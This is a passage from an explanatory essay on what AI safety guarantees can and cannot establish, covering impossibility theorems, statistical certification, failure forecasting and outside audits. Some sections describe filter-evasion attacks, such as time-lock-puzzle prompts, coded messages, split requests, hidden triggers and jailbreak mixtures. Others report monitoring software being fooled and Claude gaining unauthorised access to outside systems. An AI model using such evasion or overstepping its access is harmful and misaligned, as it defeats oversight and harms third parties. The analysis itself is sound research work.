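This is compatible with the point that bounded outputs always have an exact guard because, as Amer and colleagues explain, the two results are about different policies. Their policy forbids a fixed set of strings, while in the earlier work what is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode. A developer can enforce a fixed set perfectly, but coded messages outside it will get through. Glukhov and colleagues note that the attack also has practical limits, since the model must apply the code without mistakes and attackers usually have to choose the code before they know what the model will write.

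Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack, which needs no secret code. A user who wants ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, asks for its parts in separate conversations. Each part, such as a function that encrypts files, is harmless by itself. A validator could judge every output correctly, and the user could still assemble the ransomware. Restricting a model to a list of approved replies would prevent some of this but make the model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prefer to treat the problem as one of computer security, by limiting who has access and monitoring what users do.

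### Machines that always halt

Turing's problem arises because programs may run forever, so one response is to use only programs that stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always satisfies a given judge. But they point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input is *L* bits long, a tester can in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and run the judge on each result, which makes alignment decidable, "though intractable".

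They prefer to run the judge on each output as the model produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the software substitutes a standard reply that the judge accepts. For the deposit cap, the assistant might reply "Please check the official guidance" whenever its draft states too high a figure. Every reply the tenant receives is then one the judge accepts, and nobody has to understand the network. But the method needs a judge that a computer can run, and Melo and colleagues say defining one is the main practical difficulty.

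The guarantee can also fail when the model runs in a loop, because an agent that keeps calling the model may never produce a final output for the judge to inspect. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps, but they add that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita replied in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the difficulty remains in finite settings. Checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, but in the worst case it is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that some of those problems take an impractically long time. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, around 10<sup>44</sup>, but no computer could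 examine them all. Certifying a property across every possible finite configuration is undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

The reply is correct about the worst case, and Melo and colleagues had conceded that exhaustive checking was intractable. It matters less to a developer who wants a certificate for version 4 on known servers and so doesn't need to cover every configuration. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for AI that rewrites itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. A service could still check each version as it appears. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

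*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, makes the bolder claim that some prompts will evade any set of guardrails, even when prompts have a maximum length. But the argument concerns statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n*", some of which are true but unprovable. The conclusion about evasion does not follow, because a guard can block a prompt without determining how short a program could print it, and no prompt evades a guard that blocks everything.

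### Filters that run out of time

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) studies filters that must work much faster than the model they protect. This is the usual situation, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost as much to run, and someone would have to make sure it was safe too.

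Their attack on prompt filters uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver has to square a number a great many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The maker built *n* from two secret prime numbers and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, however many computers they have. The attack then goes as follows:

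1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. The attacker uses them, instead of real random numbers, to choose the words of an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a much more powerful filter cannot distinguish the two.

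For outputs, Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the model's replies and make it so long that even a filter with more computing time than the model cannot solve it either. A "harmfulness oracle", which represents what happens in the real world, classifies each reply as harmful or harmless based on the hidden message. This part is less convincing as a description of practical danger because only the oracle decodes the message in the proof, and a tenant could not.

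Ball and colleagues prove that there are models which no fast filter can protect. One example is enough to prove this, and they built theirs for the purpose. They admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". There is no reason for ordinary training to teach a housing assistant to search the wording of a question for a hidden puzzle. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a given product has this weakness, and it does not show how often a given filter fails.

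The contrived model does count against a filter meant to work with every model, because under the cryptographic assumptions no fast filter can protect it. A validation service that can only send prompts to a model and read the replies cannot assume that the model contains no hidden trigger.

Ball and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside the model at all. They argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have often turned out to be real. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. Such cases are a good reason to look for hidden triggers, but they do not show that most models have them.

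### What a finite number of tests can certify

A tester faces a different limit, which is that any test covers only finitely many inputs. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates this with a system that has one hidden number θ between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" to every input above θ. The system counts as aligned if it says yes to at least 95% of inputs, so θ can be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If no test falls in that range, both systems give identical results, and the tester must pass both or fail both. Any *n* tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

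A tester who knows that the limit is 0.05 can tell the two systems apart with one test, at the input 0.05, which weakens the example. Agarwal's general bound avoids this problem by setting the limit only after the tester has chosen the inputs. The example's lesson still holds for testers who see only a language model's outputs, because nobody knows where the bad replies begin. Someone who can read θ in the system's code does not need to test anything, so a validation service has reason to ask for more than an API.

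Agarwal combines this limit on evidence with one on computation. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Agarwal accepts that this is the relevant obstacle for deployed models, rather than Rice's theorem, because their context windows are finite. The result is a trilemma in which no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that stays manageable as systems grow.

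Any two of these are possible together. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Methods that calculate limits on a network's output are sound and fast, but they may leave good systems uncertified or cover only some inputs. Benchmarks are fast to run and easy to apply to everything, but a bad system can score well.

Agarwal tried a fast, sound method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The network's output was supposed to stay above a threshold for every input in a square. The method certified regions of up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for regions of 64% or more. This shows that a method can become inconclusive as the region grows, but it is poor evidence that the method rejected a good network. The network was right at only 95% of the points Agarwal checked, so the property may have been false somewhere in the square.

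### What a seller can truthfully say

If a model can write any program, and "harmful" refers to what programs do when they run, no seller can truthfully promise to block all harmful code and pass all the rest. A seller also cannot offer a tool that correctly certifies every guard a customer submits. Ten million clean test results do not prove that a model behaves well on every possible prompt.

A seller can still make more modest claims, some of them absolute. It can promise that a guard blocks every reply containing a phrase on a list and passes every other reply. It can promise that a monitor stops every transfer above two months' rent, as long as all transfers go through it. It can even promise that nothing forbidden gets through under an undecidable policy, if it admits that the guard will also block some permitted replies.

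Agarwal wants anyone making a safety claim to state which property the claim gives up, which inputs it covers and what lies outside them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. Agarwal notes that this figure describes a set of internal test prompts and puts no limit on the model's behavior on other prompts.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about guarantees for open-ended use, but it also accepts that these results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. None of the theorems shows how often version 4 of the housing assistant misleads a tenant. To estimate that, someone has to decide what counts as misleading and read a sample of the assistant's replies.

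## The case for measuring and bounding failure rates

Suppose a housing lawyer reads 10,000 of the assistant's replies and finds no misstatement of the deposit cap. She has learned something about how often the assistant can be wrong, but she hasn't proved that its next reply will be right. Some researchers think a guarantee should likewise state a failure rate and the confidence in it. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that because prompts vary so much, some will always draw a biased reply, so a certificate has to state how often that happens.

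### What a clean sample rules out

Let *p* be the failure rate, the probability that a reply fails when a tester draws a prompt from a described source and samples one reply. If the draws are independent, the chance that *n* replies in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

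(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For the lawyer's 10,000 replies, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would contain no failures.

The formula does not include the number of possible replies, so the bound is the same for a model with 10<sup>530</sup> of them, too many for anyone to check, as for a program with a thousand possible outputs. The theorems about undecidable policies don't rule out this method, because the judge has to reach a verdict only on the replies in the sample. The tester needs no access to the model's inner workings, so a validation service could do all this through an API.

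*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. The table shows how many failures remain possible even when a test sample contains none.

| Clean replies in the sample | 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures this rate would produce in a billion replies |
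|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The last column shows upper bounds, not forecasts. An assistant that passed 10,000 checks may never fail, but it could also misinform 300,000 people. To certify a failure rate below one in a million, the service needs about three million replies with no failures. A lawyer who spent one minute on each reply and worked 2,000 hours a year would take 25 years to read them.

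A validation service can support a modest promise by checking a few thousand replies. The hypothetical certificate for the deposit cap, which promises fewer than one misstatement in a thousand replies, requires lawyers to read 2,995 replies and find no misstatements. If they read only 2,000 and found none, the service could certify a rate below about one in 670.

The arithmetic depends on how the tester collects the sample. Ten thousand replies to the same hundred questions reveal little about the other questions tenants ask, and they don't count as 10,000 independent draws from tenants' questions. The tester also has to fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the figures look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. If the developer repairs a fault partway through, the tester has to restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

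### When some replies fail

A sample of that size will often contain a few failures. A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 handles any number of them. Let α be the permitted chance of error, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and suppose the judge finds *x* failures in *n* replies. The upper limit *p*<sub>U</sub> is the rate at which a sample this good or better would have a probability of only α/2:

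Σ<sub>*k*=0…*x*</sub> C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sub>U</sub><sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> = α/2.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* replies fail. The lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more failures would have a probability of α/2. Three misstatements in 10,000 replies give an interval from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. The chance that the interval misses the true failure rate is at most α and often lower.

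If none of *n* replies fails, the lower limit of a two-sided interval is zero and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3.7/*n* at 95% confidence. This is higher than the one-sided limit of about 3/*n* because half of the permitted error probability, α, is assigned to the lower limit. The 9% bound in the Wi-Fi experiment by Nazeri and colleagues is two-sided and corresponds to 38 replies with no failures. A service that promises only an upper limit can use 3/*n* if it decides to do so before seeing the results.

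### The precedent of aircraft software

Engineers had this argument decades ago about software that flies aircraft. The requirement they quoted most often for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

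Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. For a system allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights, a tester running a single unit would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 units at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely covered more than ten units.

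Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. Butler and Finelli projected the trend forward and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the aircraft standard. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The easy bugs show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

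Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight controls do not qualify, because they process ten or more inputs every second. Language models share some of the advantage of systems with rare inputs. A developer can run many copies at once without waiting for customers to ask questions, so producing three million replies is feasible.

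Butler and Finelli noted that a tester also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They observed that faster computers had made very extensive testing possible, and that testing was now more likely to be limited by doubts about the test equipment and the method for judging whether an answer is right.

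Their 1993 paper also offers another way to read a clean record. They asked what an observer who began with no idea of the failure rate should believe after *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

A system that has run for some number of hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. If we count replies instead of hours, an assistant that has given 10,000 replies without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 10,000, and about one chance in 100,000 of getting through the next billion.

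An observer can do better only by starting with good reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini found that the developer's record adds little. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success. Ten out of ten is a good record for most purposes, but it is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

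### Certifying bias with 50 samples

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues built LLMCert-B, a system that applies the Clopper-Pearson method to bias. Each test uses prompts that differ only in a demographic group. For example, the model completes a sentence about a worker in some profession, once for a man and once for a woman. Software places the same randomly chosen text in front of both prompts, and a bias detector compares the two replies. The certificate bounds the probability that the replies are unbiased when the added text comes from a stated source.

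One source was strings of random tokens. Another mixed instructions from jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training) and sometimes replaced a word at random. A third slightly altered the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model, which works only with open models. Each certificate used 50 samples and a 95% confidence level. The table shows averages over 250 sentences about professions for some of the models tested. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

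| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Unbiased with one standard jailbreak | Certified range with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |

Testing a range of prompts can reveal weaknesses that a benchmark with a single version of an attack would miss. GPT-4 looked almost perfect on a fixed set of questions, with or without the standard jailbreak, but noticeably worse when the jailbreak varied.

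The good results are weaker than they look. Fifty clean samples give a lower limit of 93%, so no model could have received a better certificate than "93–100% unbiased". That still allows for 7% biased replies, which would be unacceptable in a housing service. The detector also counted refusals as unbiased, which raised the scores of models that declined to answer, and it matched human judgments in only 76% of cases. Each of a model's 250 certificates has a 5% chance of error, so about a dozen could be wrong.

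The design would suit the housing assistant well. The service could send the assistant pairs of rental enquiries that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity and compare the advice. With 3,000 pairs instead of 50, the certificate could rule out a rate of biased advice much above one in a thousand.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) built *Lumos*, a programming language for writing such tests. A short program describes a source of prompts, and the software draws independent samples from it and computes the limits. They argue that statistical certificates of this kind are the strongest guarantees available for deployed models, because methods that analyse a network directly do not work on models that large and need access that developers rarely give.

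Their driving tests show how much the certified range depends on the source of prompts. They gave 200 simulated road scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images, and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. The certified range for correct answers was 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. Both certificates are correct, but a buyer who saw only the clear-weather one would not know how rarely the model answers correctly in heavy rain.

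### Searching the tree of replies

Sampling is a poor way to study very rare failures, because the sample usually contains none. Nazeri and colleagues found a way to prove that a model does fail at least so often, without waiting for a failure to turn up by chance. Their method works on one fixed prompt and treats the possible replies as a tree:

1. The root is an empty reply, and each branch adds one token. The probability of any point is the product of the token probabilities leading to it.
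2. If the text so far already counts as harmful, so does every continuation. The search adds the probability of that point to a running total and does not go further down the branch.
3. The search repeats this on other branches until it runs out of time.

The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because it counts only harmful replies the model can produce, and counts each one once. Unlike a confidence bound, it has no 5% chance of being wrong. To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, and steered the search towards text that resembled the harmful ones. If this guide is poor, the search finds less harm, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

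Sampling had found no harmful reply to the Wi-Fi prompt. With the same settings and the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the tree search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4.3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or about one in 23 million. For a prompt asking for the best ways to rob a bank, the search proved that the probability was at least 1.3 in a million at one temperature setting. If a million people sent that prompt at that setting, the model would on average give at least one harmful answer, as the judge defined harm.

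A lower bound like this can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. In one experiment at a low temperature, the search returned zero only because it found nothing before the budget ran out. The true rate for the Wi-Fi prompt could be anywhere between one in 23 million and one in eleven. A developer who advertised the lower figure as the model's failure rate would be misusing the method.

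The method also works only for harms that later words cannot undo, such as the use of a banned word. If a reply says "Landlords may deduct the cost of damage", the assistant can still correct it by adding that ordinary wear does not count, so a search that stopped at the first sentence would count good replies as failures. The service would also need the model's token probabilities, which a customer who receives only text does not have.

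*Lumos* extends this kind of analysis from one prompt to many. Chaudhary and colleagues used Beaver, a program that computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt does not reveal private data. They ran it on 50 prompts at a time, each containing a request for someone's email address and a random mixture of jailbreak instructions, then combined the results into one 95% confidence interval. Over ten tests, the intervals averaged 39–90% for a small Llama model and 52–76% for a small Qwen model.

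These ranges are wide because Beaver cannot check every possible reply to each prompt and because 50 prompts are a small sample of those that could arise. When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt and used Clopper-Pearson, the range was 94–99% for both models, which is much narrower and makes them look far better.

The narrow range does not overlap with the wide ones. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the sampled replies reflect only the models' default settings for choosing tokens, while Beaver covers everything the models could generate. A certificate based on samples therefore has to include the settings the tester used, and it no longer applies if a customer changes them.

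### Filters with a calibrated threshold

The methods so far measure a model and leave its replies alone. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques, can instead adjust a filter until its output meets a target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, use it to remove doubtful claims from a model's answers. They improve on an earlier filter by Mohri and Hashimoto, which works like this:

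1. Collect a calibration set of prompts and replies. A language model splits each reply into separate claims, and people mark each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a score for how confident the model seems to be in it.
3. For each reply, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims.
4. Sort these thresholds and choose one high enough for the target. With 99 calibration replies and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest.
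5. In each new reply, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold.

If the new reply comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the filtered reply contains no false claim. Statisticians call the assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new replies would not change their probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the filter then has to delete more.

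In tests on medical questions with a 90% target, the earlier filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by finding better scores. They also let the target vary, so that most replies keep at least 70% of their claims and come with a calibrated probability of being free of errors, usually between 50% and 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, the 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target left it almost intact. A patient might well prefer the longer answer, but most people expect more from a guarantee than a 63% chance of no errors.

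The 90% is also an average over prompts. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered replies were correct much less often on subjects that probably appear rarely in training data. A tenant asking about an unusual lease could also get less reliable replies. Their method can make the probabilities accurate within groups that someone names in advance, such as medical fields, but no method can do so for every individual prompt without making strong assumptions or giving useless answers.

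A more basic problem for the carpet reply is that the mathematics assumes that deleting claims never makes a reply worse and that an empty reply is always acceptable. This works for falsehoods, but suppose the assistant had written, "Landlords may deduct the cost of damage. Ordinary wear does not count." If the second sentence scored below the threshold, the filter would delete it and turn a good answer into the misleading one.

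### Choosing instructions that keep risk within limits

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies similar statistics to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before every user's message. The developer chooses a measure of risk, the highest acceptable risk α and a permitted chance of error δ. (In Clopper-Pearson, α is the chance of error.) The method tests each candidate prompt on a set of sample queries, computes an upper bound on its risk and keeps the prompts whose bounds are below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt it keeps has a true risk no higher than α.

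In one test, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries. They wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies would score no more than 0.05 on an automatic measure of toxicity. The prompt that scored highest for helpfulness exceeded this limit. When they ranked its replies by toxicity, the reply at the 92.5th percentile advised a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. With the prompt that their method selected, the model refused the same request.

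This is a useful way to choose between instructions, and a developer can apply it to a model it reaches only through an API. But the guarantee sets no limit on the worst 7.5% of replies, which are the ones most likely to hurt somebody. Zollo and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not cover each individual. The guarantees also assume that the sample queries come from the same source as real ones. When Zollo and colleagues switched to hostile queries, the typical toxicity slightly exceeded a bound they had computed from ordinary ones.

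### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

If three million clean replies are too many to check, a developer might try to estimate how often a rare failure occurs from less data. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make a small model, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular token. They first ran about four billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the events.

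In one approach, importance sampling, the tester picks inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for that bias. If the tester makes some input 1,000 times more common than it really is, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, but it is useful only if the search finds some failures. The other approach fits a curve to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how often they would reach the level that produces the token. This can work even when nobody finds a failing input, but it depends on the curve having the right shape far beyond the data. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

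Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized models. They start from the fact that a model can give a good reply even when it had some chance of giving a bad one. Suppose the assistant states the deposit cap correctly, but the model gave the wrong answer, "three", a probability of 0.01. A tester who records only the reply would count a success and miss the risk shown by that probability, which they call the query's elicitation probability.

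Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those maxima grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). For large *n*, the score that one query in *n* exceeds lies close to a straight line:

ψ<sub>*n*</sub> ≈ *c* + *d* log *n*.

They fit *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

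One test of the forecasts used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to measure how likely various Claude models were to give harmful information. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests that forecast the risk from the single most dangerous query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

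These are good forecasts for so little data, but they are not bounds. A confidence bound has a known maximum chance of being wrong for any model, as long as the sampling is sound, and a forecast from the straight line does not. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance can shift a result based on only ten scores, and that a small test may not reveal how the most extreme queries behave. For instance, if one tenant in 50,000 uses a phrase that makes the assistant apply another country's law, 900 ordinary questions may give no hint of it. Nazeri and colleagues likewise object that both lines of work provide estimates without guarantees of accuracy.

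Researchers are still improving the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps with a one in ten chance each have a combined probability of one in a million, and a tester can measure each step with a modest sample. The paper also proposes a new way to score such methods, because underestimates hide real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time.

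A forecast is most useful when it predicts a problem. If a forecast based on 900 test questions predicts that one tenant in 50,000 will get the wrong deposit cap, the developer has good reason to look for the fault before release, even if the true figure is one in 200,000. If the forecast is one in a billion, the service still cannot certify that rate, because 900 replies with no failures only support an upper bound of about one in 300 at 95% confidence.

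## The case for relying on outside assessors

A forecast from 900 test replies may suggest that the housing assistant has a fault, but it does not show what causes the fault or whether the developer already knew. Someone who could read the complaints the developer has received and question its engineers might learn both in an afternoon. People who favour outside assessment want the public to rely on assessors who have this kind of access and are qualified and independent of the developer. The assessor weighs the evidence and signs a judgment, without promising a proof or an error rate.

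Outside assessors are usually compared to financial auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, accounting firms risk their reputations on the accounts they sign, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing Enron's. Makers of electrical goods similarly rely on outside laboratories to test their appliances.

Developers have their own reason to want assessors. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An assessor can read this material in confidence and tell the public what they conclude from it.

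### What an assessor can see

An assessor with only API access is in the same position as a customer. They can bound the failure rate but cannot rule out a hidden trigger, and they have to trust the developer that tenants use the same version they tested. The model may also behave differently with assessors than with other users. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found small changes in models' behaviour depending on who seemed to be asking.

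An assessor with access to a model's internals can also see its weights (parameters), its token probabilities and the reasoning it writes before it answers. The assessor can then find risks that a sample of replies may not reveal, such as a 1% chance of stating the wrong deposit cap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that these models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably work. Part of the evidence was the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An assessor needs a company's records to check such a statement, because weights alone do not reveal how a developer trained a model.

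Outside assessors working inside a company can test its safeguards as well as its models. In a test that nobody could have run through an API, one METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software did not check the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR found that it would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had. METR concluded that current models, which have to reason in writing, would have great difficulty disabling the software.

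An outside assessor's request for records can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts that METR had requested came across a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

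The table applies the three levels of access to the housing assistant.

| Access | What the assessor can inspect | What this could establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Replies to the assessor's own prompts | How often sampled replies misstate the deposit cap | Hidden triggers, and whether tenants get the same version |
| Model internals | Weights, token probabilities, written reasoning | How likely the model was to state the wrong cap when it happened to state the right one | How the developer trained the model, and what tenants have complained about |
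| Records and staff | Training records, incident reports, monitoring systems, interviews | Whether the developer knew of a fault and what it did | Anything that nobody wrote down or is willing to mention |

Records are of little use without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to staff. Anthropic began to offer such access in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks at the company, use its equipment and can work with its internal tools.

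### What the White House accord commits companies to

Outside assessment is now also a public commitment. On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies joined President Trump in agreeing to a set of voluntary safety standards that includes independent audits, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. The accord gave no dates. In early December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

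- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

All of this is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet the deadline and have no findings to show for another year. The White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

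The accord also does not settle who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. That is a reason for caution about the proposed remedy, but anyone can check the criticism against the accord.

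The housing developer would get little from an audit under the accord. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could examine those controls thoroughly without reading any replies to tenants.

### What the law requires

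California passed the first of the current state laws, Senate Bill 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a system in which developers design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies have powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Illinois went further in 2026. Its Senate Bill 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. California's new laws regulate the auditors instead. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has so far asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, and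 Transparency Coalition expects a bill there in early 2027.

Illinois requires annual audits, but the process for deciding who counts as an auditor is in California law. The Illinois rules also focus on catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass its audit even if its assistant regularly misleads tenants about wear and tear.

At the federal level, outside assessment still depends on developers' consent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made voluntary agreements with several developers to see their models before release, and an executive order in June formalised such reviews, according to the accounting firm EY. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals for stronger arrangements from industry, state and federal lawmakers, and the executive branch. Some would have a government body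 assess and approve AI systems before release. Others would create a single independent or semi-independent organisation to test them, or place outside assessors inside the companies. Requiring approval before release would end the reliance on consent, because a developer could not sell a model that it refused to submit.

Requiring audits by law does not guarantee that they will be useful. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI tools used in hiring, but the Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change what employers did. The Center also warns that badly designed assessments can protect AI companies more than they protect the public.

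### METR's reviews of Anthropic

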